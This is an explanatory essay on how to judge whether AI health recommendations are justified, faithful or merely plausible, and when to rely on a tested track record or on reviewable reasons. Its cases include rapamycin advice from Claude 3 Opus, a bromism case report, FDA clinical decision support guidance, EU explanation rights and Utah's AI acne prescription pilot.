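# Justified explanations for AI health recommendations and how to check them

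## What an explanation of a health recommendation has to do

An AI health recommendation is advice from an AI system to take, avoid or change something for one's health, such as a drug, a supplement, a diet or a sleeping habit. Most people get such advice from a chatbot. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial, cites OpenAI's report that over 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice. The advice usually comes with reasons, which may include how a drug acts in the body, mentions of studies and links to sources, and the person who asked often has little else to go on. These reasons can fail because the evidence doesn't support the advice, or because they had nothing to do with how the system arrived at it.

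Fuellen, Kulaga and colleagues (2024) give a typical example in *Validation Requirements for AI-based Intervention-Evaluation in Aging and Longevity Research and Practice*. In April 2024 they asked Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, "Should I take 5 mg Rapamycin once a week?" The user was a 50-year-old man, moderately overweight, with a slow response to vaccination and high levels of IGF-1, a growth hormone signal in the blood. Rapamycin is a prescription drug that some healthy people take off-label (for a purpose regulators have not approved) in the hope of staying healthy and living longer.

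Fuellen and colleagues asked the model the question twice, once alone and once with a list of eight requirements for a good evaluation, and printed the summary from each answer. One summary lists modest fat loss, better immune function and general longevity benefits. It attributes them to periodic inhibition of mTOR, a protein that regulates cell growth, and to autophagy, the process by which cells break down and recycle their own parts. According to this summary, the drug is unlikely to impair metabolism at this dose, may not reliably lower IGF-1, and has relatively benign side effects. Numbered citations follow nearly every claim, but the published figure does not list the sources. The other summary is more guarded. It includes the facts that long-term risks in humans are unknown and that the US Food and Drug Administration has not approved this use, and it calls the drug "not a panacea,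 especially for weight loss". So the same model, asked about the same man, counted fat loss as a benefit in one thread and played it down in the other. Both summaries advise him to see a physician.

Claude 3 Opus is several generations old and shouldn't be used to judge current models. Its answer is still a good example because it includes, in a few sentences, most of what such explanations contain: benefits, a mechanism, a dose, side effects, facts about the patient, and citations.

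### Justified, faithful and plausible

An explanation is justified if its stated reasons are true and adequately support the recommendation. Here, that depends on whether weekly rapamycin really does these things for a man like this one, and whether those effects outweigh the risks. An explanation is faithful if it names what actually led the system to its recommendation. That depends on whether the man's slow vaccination response had any part in leading Claude 3 Opus to its qualified endorsement, or whether the model would have written much the same to anyone who asked about rapamycin. An explanation is plausible if it sounds convincing to a reader, whether or not it is justified or faithful. The rapamycin answer is plausible, with its hedges and citations.

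The contrast between faithful and plausible explanations comes from research on language-processing systems. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a system in which a second component, trained on explanations written by people, writes the explanations. The component learns to produce what people find convincing, but its text need not reflect how the system reached its decision. They also imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in such a setting. A patient who reads a chatbot's reasons for a health recommendation is in much the same position as the judge.

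Jacovi and Goldberg think even a careful reader cannot judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. A reader's approval measures how plausible the explanation is. Better decisions by users don't show that the explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would trust the highlighted words more than the highlighted punctuation and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

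They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. A short explanation approximates a very large calculation and has to lose information, so a determined critic will always find some input where the explanation doesn't match the calculation. They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given task or range of inputs. For rapamycin, it would be worth knowing that the advice to healthy middle-aged men is based on the stated reasons, even if the advice to people with kidney disease is not.

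Justification is independent of all this, since a system can give a perfectly faithful account of a bad decision. Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot that she is always tired, that a friend swears by iron tablets, and that a blood test showed low ferritin, which usually means that the body's iron stores have run down. The chatbot recommends iron tablets. That may well be good advice, but the explanation that comes with it could be any of these:

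| Explanation | Reason it states | What led to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Justified and faithful | Her ferritin is low, and iron tablets refill low stores | The ferritin result |
| Justified, not faithful | Her ferritin is low, and iron tablets refill low stores | The friend's enthusiasm |
| Faithful, not justified | She is tired, and tired people lack iron | The tiredness |
| Neither | A large trial found that iron cures tiredness in everyone (no such trial exists) | The friend's enthusiasm |

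She might find all four convincing. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* that medical chatbots in general can likewise reach a correct answer through spurious reasoning or give a persuasive rationale for a wrong one. A justified but unfaithful explanation can hide a flaw in the system even when, as here, the advice and the reasons are sound. If the system responds to the friend and ignores the ferritin, it will also recommend iron to a man who has the same sort of friend but already has too much iron in his blood. A faithful explanation with a bad reason at least gives a doctor the chance to see the mistake.

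### How a language model produces an answer and its reasons

Chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks with billions of numbers that are set during training. In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) trace the history of these models and find one theme throughout, predicting a word from its context. Given a stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The system uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process on the longer text until the answer is complete.

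The sentences that give advice and the sentences that give reasons come out of this same procedure, and their order matters. Write *q* for the question, *a* for the advice and *e* for the explanation. If the advice comes first, the probability of the whole answer is

P(*a*, *e* | *q*) = P(*a* | *q*) × P(*e* | *q*, *a*).

The explanation does not appear in the first factor because the model wrote the advice before the reasons, so the written reasons could not have influenced the advice. The same considerations may still have affected the network's internal calculation, but the text alone is not enough to establish that. If the model writes the reasons first, they can influence the advice, but they do not necessarily do so.

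Many current models write a long passage of working text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before the visible response, which is the answer and explanation that the user sees. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* describes how the model uses the trace to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon what does not work. Users mostly cannot see the trace, although it seems the obvious place to look for the real reasons behind a recommendation. Anthropic never returns the raw trace. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but on newer models they have to request it.

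OpenAI has also kept raw traces hidden. When it began showing fuller summaries for its o3-mini model in early 2025, a representative said the raw text is hard to understand, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*. The company had earlier cited competitive advantage as a reason too. A further step simplified the summaries and removed "unsafe" reasoning. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show their traces, but *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) notes that these can be long and confusing.

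Even a complete trace would not be enough to establish what led to the advice. Afolabi and colleagues cite several studies in which traces did not reliably show the computation behind an answer. For someone outside the company that built the model, the practical way to test faithfulness is to change something in the input and see whether the recommendation changes.

### Where the evidence comes from

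A model without access to documents writes from what it learned in training, some of which is out of date. Some of its output is convincing but factually wrong, which Atakishiyev and colleagues and most of the field call hallucination. A common remedy is retrieval, in which the system searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the input before the model answers. In the method that Fuellen and colleagues describe for scientific papers, software turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the search picks out texts whose numbers are close to those of the question. They asked their rapamycin question in Perplexity Pro, a service that combines web search with language models, which is why the answer has numbered citations. Retrieval gives readers sources to check, but it does not guarantee that a source supports the sentence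 it is attached to, or that the model would have written anything different without that source.

The evidence a source needs to provide depends on the claim. The claim that rapamycin would improve this man's immune function is causal. It means that his immune function would be better if he took the drug than if he didn't. Nobody can observe both outcomes in the same man, so a randomised trial compares groups instead. Researchers assign volunteers by chance to the intervention or to a comparison, often a dummy pill, and measure how each group fares. Because chance decides who gets the drug, the groups should otherwise be alike, apart from random differences that tend to be smaller in larger trials. In an observational study, people make their own choices and researchers only record what happens. Fuellen and colleagues point out that health-conscious people who take rapamycin may well do other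 healthy things too, which makes it hard to know what the drug contributed.

Even a good trial supports advice to a particular person only to the extent that the person resembles its participants. Fuellen and colleagues note that an exact match is rare. Evaluators usually have to assume that two blood markers are comparable, that two interventions are similar enough, or that an effect at one dose carries over to another. Any of these assumptions can be wrong, and neither of the rapamycin summaries shows which of them the promised benefits depend on.

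### Why advice to healthy people needs more care

Fuellen and colleagues suggest that correctness may matter particularly for longevity interventions, because the people who take them are healthy and want to remain so. A seriously ill patient may have a lot to gain from a risky drug. The 50-year-old man has less to gain soon and can still suffer the side effects. Any benefit would come decades later, perhaps as an illness he did not get. Someone who takes a painkiller for a headache finds out within hours whether it helped, but after twenty years of weekly rapamycin, the man could not tell whether the drug had affected his health, good or bad. Since he can't learn from experience whether the advice was wrong, he depends much more on the quality of the reasons he got at the start.

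Users may also be less wary of such products. In the survey *Public knowledge, attitudes, and perceptions of the use of ChatGPT for self-diagnosis*, respondents most often asked ChatGPT about beauty products, vitamins and dietary supplements. The researchers infer that people rely on it more readily when they perceive less risk. But the researchers also list supplements, along with medications and sleep aids, among the topics where unchecked advice may be more dangerous.

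*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a peer-reviewed case report, describes a 60-year-old man with no medical or psychiatric history. He had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find only literature on reducing sodium, so he decided to eliminate chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He then went to an emergency department, convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day of admission he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, against an upper reference limit of 7.3. He stayed for three weeks, and two weeks after discharge he was stable without medication.

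It is uncertain how much of this was due to ChatGPT. The doctors never had access to the conversation, and they infer from the dates that he used version 3.5 or 4.0. He recalled reading there that bromide can replace chloride, which the doctors think likely referred to other purposes, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, the reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

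If the man got a similar reply, the statement about bromide may have been true as chemistry, but it did not support eating bromide. Someone who checked the reply only for false sentences could have approved it, because the fault was in the step from the reason to the action.

Newer chatbots seem to avoid this mistake. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth put the man's question to four of them and reported in October 2026 that none repeated it, though he found a problem with what they left out. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* describes a study that found similar gaps in the answers of four major chatbots, which failed to mention emergency precautions related to miscarriage and suggested that heartburn was probably benign without considering the patient's history. A patient will have more trouble noticing a missing warning than a strange instruction,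 and such an answer can give too little support to act on even if every sentence in it is true.

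## Choosing between reasons a reader can review and a tested track record

Someone deciding whether to rely on an AI system's health advice can read the system's reasons and judge whether they support the advice. Or they can check how its advice has done in tests and rely on it if the results were good, whatever reasons it gives. A hospital that buys a tool makes this choice once for thousands of patients. The man who asked about weekly rapamycin also makes it when he looks up the studies behind the summary instead of asking how often such summaries are right.

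The choice matters more because the most accurate systems are often not the easiest to explain. A neural network that reads scans or predicts deaths works from patterns among a great many numbers, and people call it a black box because nobody can follow its calculation step by step. A language model is also a black box, even though it writes fluent reasons.

### Medicine already uses treatments nobody can explain

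The best-known argument for relying on a tested track record starts from the fact that doctors already prescribe drugs without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for over half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. Experience and later trials showed that both drugs helped patients anyway.

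Treatments with good explanations behind them have also harmed many patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. The theory was sensible, but clinical trials showed it was false. In the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer to try to prevent it. They stopped the trial early because these people developed more cancer, and died more often, than the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical development are never approved, though most of those that fail had a plausible theory behind them.

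Doctors' judgement is often opaque too. A physician who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses goes beyond what any trial has tested, and may be unable to explain why they chose that adjustment. Another physician with the same facts might choose differently. The argument is that if patients accept this from people, it is odd to reject a more accurate machine because its recommendations can't be explained, and that patients will be harmed when the less accurate system misses their illnesses.

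Defenders of this argument want developers to check a system on data from several places, compare it with standard care in trials that measure outcomes patients care about, and keep checking it after release. They would also restrict each system to the tasks it has passed. A company's statement that its chatbot scores well on medical questions is much weaker evidence than they require.

The argument also counts against much of the rapamycin summary, which relies on mTOR and autophagy to make the drug's benefits believable. Beta-carotene's supposed benefits had a believable explanation too. But the argument gives the man no other reason to take rapamycin, since its long-term effects in healthy people are unknown.

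A track record is also harder to apply to an AI adviser than to a drug. Aspirin tablets are much alike, so we can learn about the rest by testing some of them. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, and Claude 3 Opus gave the same man two different accounts of fat loss. The developer may also replace the model within months. A chatbot's track record therefore applies to one version, used for one range of questions, and a reviewer has to check whether the current question falls within that range.

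### Trusting a result and acting on it

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a philosophical defence of relying on a track record. Under their view, computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a system's result if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. For example, medical staff may trust the chemotherapy doses calculated by an imaginary system because it is reliable, even if none of them can reconstruct the calculation.

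They take four signs of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

- Developers have compared the system's output with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Researchers have checked that the results don't come from some quirk of the model.
- The system, and the methods used to build it, have a history of successes and failures that people can examine.
- Experts have judged the system and its results.

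Only the third is a track record in the everyday sense. The others require work before the system is used on patients, and the last depends on subject experts. Durán and Jongsma add that reliability can vary between institutions, as it did for IBM's Watson for Oncology at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

Durán and Jongsma also argue against relying on explanations. Suppose a second program produces a chart showing which features led the first program to its diagnosis. The user now has to trust the chart. If the second program is as opaque as the first, the user has no better grounds for believing the chart than for believing the diagnosis. The same problem arises for developers who request a summary of Claude's reasoning trace, because a different model writes the summary. Durán and Jongsma still think transparency can help show that a system is reliable, but they don't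 think it is enough on its own.

The second half of their paper qualifies the first by arguing that a doctor may be justified in believing a result but not in acting on it. They describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others would think it safer to wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups accept the prediction but disagree about which risk to take, so a better accuracy figure wouldn't settle the disagreement.

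In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of this compelling but still see reasons for fear, the first being that a justified belief is not enough to justify an action. This is especially true of recommendations. A diagnosis is a belief about the patient that a later test may confirm, but advice to take a drug also includes a judgement about which risks are worth taking. A system with an excellent record of predictions can therefore still give advice that a particular patient has good reason to refuse.

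### Whether an explanation can vouch for one patient

The case against explanations is also empirical. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that when a doctor is deciding about an individual patient, current explanation methods are unlikely to build trust, show how the system decides or reduce bias, as people want them to.

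One of the methods Ghassemi and her co-authors discuss is the heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most affected the output. On a chest X-ray, the map may highlight the area where a radiologist would look for pneumonia. This reassures the doctor, but the map doesn't show whether the system responded to cloudy lung tissue, the edge of the heart or some texture that no doctor would consider relevant. The doctor has to guess, and usually guesses in the system's favour. Ghassemi and her co-authors would rather have thorough validation, both on the developer's own data and on data from elsewhere.

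Their paper predates medical chatbots, which can give reasons in writing. A chatbot can state that the man's slow vaccination response favours rapamycin, which no heat map could do, so a doctor has less need to guess what the explanation means. But the explanation may be unfaithful, meaning that the stated reason had nothing to do with the recommendation. Testing for this requires repeated runs with altered facts, which a doctor has no time to do during a consultation.

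Ghassemi does think explanations can and should help people audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of one of her talks. An auditor can look for patterns across hundreds of explanations, so one misleading example does less harm than it would at a bedside. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explainable AI more strongly in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. They accept that some of the criticisms are valid, but argue that clinical validation alone can't protect people from losing control of the systems they use.

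The 2021 criticism remains strong for individual decisions, and an explanation can't certify a system. But readers can still learn something from stated reasons, because they can check some of them against the facts without knowing anything about the system. For the woman with low ferritin, a doctor can look at the blood test.

### Rare cases, new populations and the patient's own reasons

The most serious weakness of a track record is that it is an average, so it can hide failures in small groups of patients. Suppose developers test a system on 1,000 people, of whom 20 have kidney disease. If it gives bad advice to all 20 and good advice to everyone else, it is right 98 per cent of the time. A patient with kidney disease who relies on that figure will be misled. He might avoid harm if the system explains that its recommended dose assumes normal kidney function.

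Small tests also leave room for rare disasters. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 100 cases without a serious error, the true rate of such errors could still be about 3 per cent, and after 3,000 it could still be about one in a thousand. Even that might be too high for a drug that healthy people would take for decades.

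The second weakness appears when a system is used outside the setting that produced its record. In a much-discussed case, a neural network learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept them alive. A hospital that used the prediction to send these patients home would have removed the care that made the prediction accurate.

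Both sides use this example. Supporters of explanation point out that a doctor who could see the rule about asthma would have noticed the danger. Supporters of testing reply that the network correctly predicted who dies under current practice, and that the mistake would be to use it to answer a different question. That reply is fair, but somebody still has to notice that the question has changed. Most doctors would notice a problem if they saw a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, but they couldn't detect it from an accuracy figure.

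Reasons also matter to the patient. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch consider a future in which AI systems are more accurate than doctors. Doctors would then have some obligation to follow the systems' advice, but often couldn't tell patients the reasons for it. In patient-centred medicine, patients are supposed to judge a treatment in the light of their own values, which is hard to do with only a success rate. The man with the rapamycin question might care more about avoiding infections over the next five years than about a possible extra year at 90, so he needs to know which benefits and harms the advice is based on.

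Durán and Jongsma offer a partial answer, using the example of a system that ranks treatments by how much they lengthen life and a patient who mainly wants to avoid suffering. They attribute the problem to the system offering only one option, not to its opacity. The system could list several suitable treatments, with their risks and side effects, and leave the choice to the patient and doctor. That seems right, but the list is itself a set of reasons. It leaves out how the software works but covers the consequences of each option, which are usually what matters to a patient.

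### The American test for reviewable advice

US law turns the same choice into a legal boundary. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can count as one. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on January 6 and corrected on January 29, sets out its reading of the exemption. The software has to meet all four of these conditions:

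1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records, published studies or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

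The fourth condition puts the demand for reasons into law. If a professional can check the basis of the advice, the software can reach the market without the FDA examining whether the advice is good. Otherwise, the software is a device, and the FDA can ask for evidence that it is safe and effective.

FDA recommends that developers give the professional four kinds of information. They should state what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients. They should identify the input data, including how to obtain it and how good it needs to be. They should explain in plain language how they built and validated the method, covering the general approach, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies. The output for each patient should include the relevant facts about that patient and flag anything missing or unexpected. These recommendations are not binding, and a developer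 may meet the condition another way.

Two of the agency's examples show how much detail it expects. The first is software that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs by the results in a database of clinical studies. It qualifies for the exemption because the doctor can see how the developer selected the studies, read the full reports and find a short summary of each study's strength, including its number of patients and whether it was randomised. The doctor can also see which studies best match the patient and read the warnings on the drug labels. The second, which ranks depression treatments in much the same way, remains a device because the doctor can't get the full study reports and the software doesn't identify the studies closest to the patient.

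The rapamycin summary would do badly here even if a doctor had asked for it, because it gives numbers instead of the studies and doesn't show which study involved people like this man.

FDA's standard requires more than a persuasive explanation, but its guarantees are limited. In another of the agency's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the standard partly because the doctor can't tell which variables most influenced the recommendation. This comes close to requiring faithful explanations. However, the agency describes no test of whether the variables a system names are the ones that influenced its output. Developers can check this in the code of traditional software that applies a written guideline, but a language model's list of key variables may itself be generated text that doesn't show what influenced the recommendation.

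The standard also includes part of a track record, since the professional should see validation results. FDA accepts "AI/ML techniques" as one kind of general approach, so the professional doesn't have to follow the calculation. The professional does need enough information to judge whether the system suits the patient.

Software that stays under device regulation doesn't necessarily have a better track record. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that fewer than 2 per cent of cleared AI devices are supported by randomised trials. When the FDA has cleared a product, a reviewer should still ask what the tests measured.

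### Urgent decisions and advice to patients

Reviewing reasons takes time, so FDA doesn't accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can meet the fourth condition. It cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which gets worse under time pressure. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble from ordinary records may not be regulated, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours is a device. A program that searches patient data for signs of sepsis and raises an alarm is also a device.

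The National Law Review pointed out that at least one passage in the January 6 version still treated urgency as a reason to fail the third condition as well. The January 29 correction deleted that wording from the discussion of the third condition, but several examples still cite both conditions when they describe urgent software. In practice the result is the same, because failing one condition is enough.

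Preferring a tested track record makes sense for a sepsis alarm. A nurse can't read the validation study before responding, so someone must have established beforehand that the alarm works. Reasons are still useful afterwards, when staff investigate why the alarm failed to go off.

The exemption does not cover advice to patients. FDA states in the guidance that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. The agency then refers to its older policies, including those on mobile medical apps and low-risk wellness products, under which it chooses not to enforce the rules for some software. It promises more examples as such tools develop.

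The agency doesn't describe the reasons a patient should receive. Its four sorts of information are for professionals, who have the training to read a clinical study, and it gives no equivalent list for the man asking about rapamycin at home. It is also unclear how far these rules apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because device law depends on what the maker intends the product to do, and a company may say it doesn't intend its chatbot to give medical advice. Most people who get AI health advice are therefore in the situation where the law specifies least about the reasons they should be given.

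### The end of the federal model card

Under a second set of American rules, hospitals received information about the tools they were buying. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a readmission risk score, had to give users 31 facts about it, known as its model card. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was for, what data it learned from, how the developer validated it and how well it performed. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

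ONC proposed to drop the model card in a rule known as HTI-5. It released the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on October 26, 2026 and published it two days later. The final rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, down from the 34 ONC had proposed to remove, but it still ends the model card and the risk management duty on December 28, 2026.

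Nonalgorithmic summarises several reasons ONC gave for removing the cards: clinicians rarely opened them while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for federal anti-discrimination rules. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the main readers had always been the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software, not clinicians at the bedside.

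The commenters have the stronger argument. A card that lists validation results and intended patients is mostly evidence about a track record. The right reader for that is a purchasing committee, so it isn't surprising that a doctor on a night shift didn't open it. Many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's device review, so ONC's argument about the FDA doesn't apply to them. A hospital can still ask for the same 31 facts in its contract and whenever the developer updates the model, but it now has to know to request them.

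Nonalgorithmic also gives an example of what a hospital can learn by keeping its own records. In a Medicare pilot, AI systems help decide whether to approve treatments before patients receive them. In Texas, the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and human clinical review raised the figure to 84 per cent, so the reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denials, which is the kind of fact a model card could disclose. The public knows these figures only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

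### Explanation duties in the European Union

European law gives some people a right to reasons, but the right covers less health advice than one might expect. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved in a decision that a computer makes without human involvement. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on them.

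The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused someone a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the person was entitled to an explanation, in a form they could understand, of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be sufficient. Telling the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

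The case was about credit, but the ruling also fits health advice well. The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful, so a good reason that the system didn't use would not be enough. The court's suggestion about different data is a counterfactual edit, in which someone replaces one fact about the person and checks whether the result changes. An insurer that let software refuse to pay for a treatment would probably have to give such an explanation, but a chatbot that suggests a supplement probably would not, because the user makes the decision.

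Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 also gives people the right to ask an organisation for a clear explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. The right covers a list of high-risk uses, including deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services and sorting emergency patients by urgency. AI in medical devices is generally high-risk under a different part of the Act, so Article 86 does not cover it unless the use is also on the list. For those devices, the Act focuses on informing the hospital or clinic. The developer must supply instructions that include the system's accuracy and known risks, and enough information to interpret its output. As under the FDA's fourth condition, the hospital or clinic receives both reasons and test results.

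Under the Act's original timetable, the high-risk duties apply from August 2, 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for the products. The current consolidated text of the Act gives the date that applies to a particular system. The GDPR right doesn't depend on this timetable.

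### Utah's acne prescriptions

In Utah, a regulator has deliberately set up a pilot that follows the track-record route. Since October 5, 2026, an AI system from the company Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review described the pilot that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and from then on checks a weekly sample.

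Acne is a good choice for this. It is common, so cases accumulate quickly. Patients can see within weeks or months whether their skin has improved, and most mistakes with a cream are easier to undo than those with a drug that affects the whole body. The short list also limits what the system can get wrong.

The samples are still small. If physicians find no serious error among the first 100 patients, the true rate could be as high as about 3 per cent. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent, or 60 people in every 10,000. That is tolerable if a serious error means a badly irritated face, but much less so if it means mistaking a more dangerous condition for acne. Weekly samples will eventually catch a common fault but can easily miss a rare one.

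What the physicians record also matters. If they note only whether they would have written the same prescription, the pilot measures how often the AI agrees with them, and a physician who sees the same photographs and answers as the AI may make the same mistake. A record of whether the patients' skin got better would be stronger evidence. The company should also restart at least part of the process when it changes the model, because the data from the first 500 patients are about the old one.

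### Which route suits which case

No feature of a case settles the choice alone, but several of them push clearly in one direction.

| Feature of the case | Favours a track record | Favours reviewable reasons |
|---|---|---|
| When the outcome appears | Soon, and someone records it | After years, or never visibly for one person |
| Similar cases in the tests | Many | Few, or none like this patient |
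| System and setting | Same version and similar patients | New version, new clinic or new use |
| What people want | Nearly everyone wants the same result | Patients would accept different risks |
| The reader | Has no time to check | Has the time and knowledge to check |

A reviewer can first check whether the track record covers this version of the system, this task and patients like this one, and whether it includes outcomes that matter to those patients. If it does, and a mistake would be minor and easy to reverse, the record is enough to act on. Demanding a full account of the system's reasons would add cost and might lead people to choose a worse system.

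If the track record doesn't cover the case, only the reasons can justify the recommendation, and the reviewer should check them against evidence from outside the system. A reason that nobody can check doesn't support the recommendation, so without a relevant record or a checkable reason, the recommendation is at most something to ask a doctor about.

An AI health recommendation needs both reasons a reader can review and a tested track record when an error could do serious or lasting harm, or when the right choice depends on the patient's values. A system that recommends chemotherapy should have good results in trials, and the patient should hear what each option would involve. If the decision is also urgent, testing and review of the general method must happen before anyone uses the system, and the reasons for the individual recommendation can wait until after the decision.

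By this rule, the Utah system can earn trust mainly through its results, as long as it keeps to mild acne and its short list. Weekly rapamycin for a healthy 50-year-old man is the opposite case. Any benefit may take decades to appear, people would disagree about which risks are worth taking, and no chatbot has a record of making healthy people live longer. The man has to rely on the stated reasons, so each must be specific enough for him or his doctor to check.

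## Listing what the explanation must state and scoring it

The claim that rapamycin may improve immune function is hard to check, because it leaves out how large the improvement would be, when it would appear and what to compare it with. One way to make explanations checkable is to list beforehand what they must contain, then score each answer against the list. Fuellen and colleagues wrote such a list for interventions against ageing. Researchers now use language models to score thousands of answers at a time in this way.

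### The eight requirements

Fuellen and colleagues ask eight things of a system that evaluates an intervention. The first three apply to any scientific result, the next three to health interventions and the last two to ageing research:

1. Correctness: the evaluation should be right, and the system should check the quality of the data it received about the person.
2. Usefulness and comprehensiveness: it should include all the relevant evidence and leave out what is true but irrelevant.
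3. Explainability: the results and the reasons should be clear and concise, and the reader should be able to find out how the system reached them.
4. Causal mechanisms: it should consider what the intervention itself changes in the body, with data from randomised trials where they exist.
5. Wide context: it should cover toxicity, the gap between a dose that works and a dose that harms, and social and economic factors.
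6. Standardisation: it should follow standard procedures and document its steps so that others can repeat them.
7. Longitudinal data: it should emphasise large studies that follow people over time.
8. Known biology of ageing: it should emphasise results that fit mechanisms researchers already accept.

Under the explainability requirement, the reasons given must be clear, concise and faithful. A reader can judge the first two from the text, but not whether the reasons are faithful. Fuellen and colleagues also want explanations to refer, where possible, to biological mechanisms that the intervention is known to trigger.

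The fourth requirement also covers two claims, that the intervention causes a benefit and that it does so by a certain mechanism. A trial can establish the benefit while the mechanism remains unknown, as happened with lithium. An explanation should therefore state the two claims separately and give the evidence for each.

In an explanation, the requirement about known biology can reward a familiar story, such as the one about mTOR and autophagy. Fuellen and colleagues reason that evidence is more likely to be correct if it agrees with what researchers already know, which is sensible when someone has to choose between two conflicting studies.

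Fuellen and colleagues had GPT-4 mark Claude's answers about rapamycin and Claude mark GPT-4 Turbo's, then checked whether the marks were plausible. All four answers got "good" for explainability but only "moderate" for causality. Adding the eight requirements to the question improved one of Claude's marks and four of GPT-4 Turbo's, but did not raise either model's mark for causality. The marks are weak evidence because, as Fuellen and colleagues acknowledge, having language models assess language models is "inherently circular". Still, they suggest that the models' standard for a good explanation did not require a strong causal case.

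### Intrinsic and after-the-fact explanations

Fuellen and colleagues distinguish two ways to explain an answer. An intrinsic explanation comes from the method itself and shows how it calculated the answer. An after-the-fact (post-hoc) explanation comes from studying the method from outside to see how its output depends on its input.

The difference is easiest to see in simpler systems. *In-silico Evaluation of Aging-Related Interventions Using Omics Data and Predictive Modeling* (2025) reviews programs that use data such as gene activity to predict whether a compound will lengthen life. Some of them multiply each measurement by a weight and add up the results. The weights are an intrinsic explanation because the program uses them to calculate the prediction. A neural network is harder to interpret, so researchers may apply a separate technique, such as Shapley values, which estimate how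 much each input contributed to the prediction.

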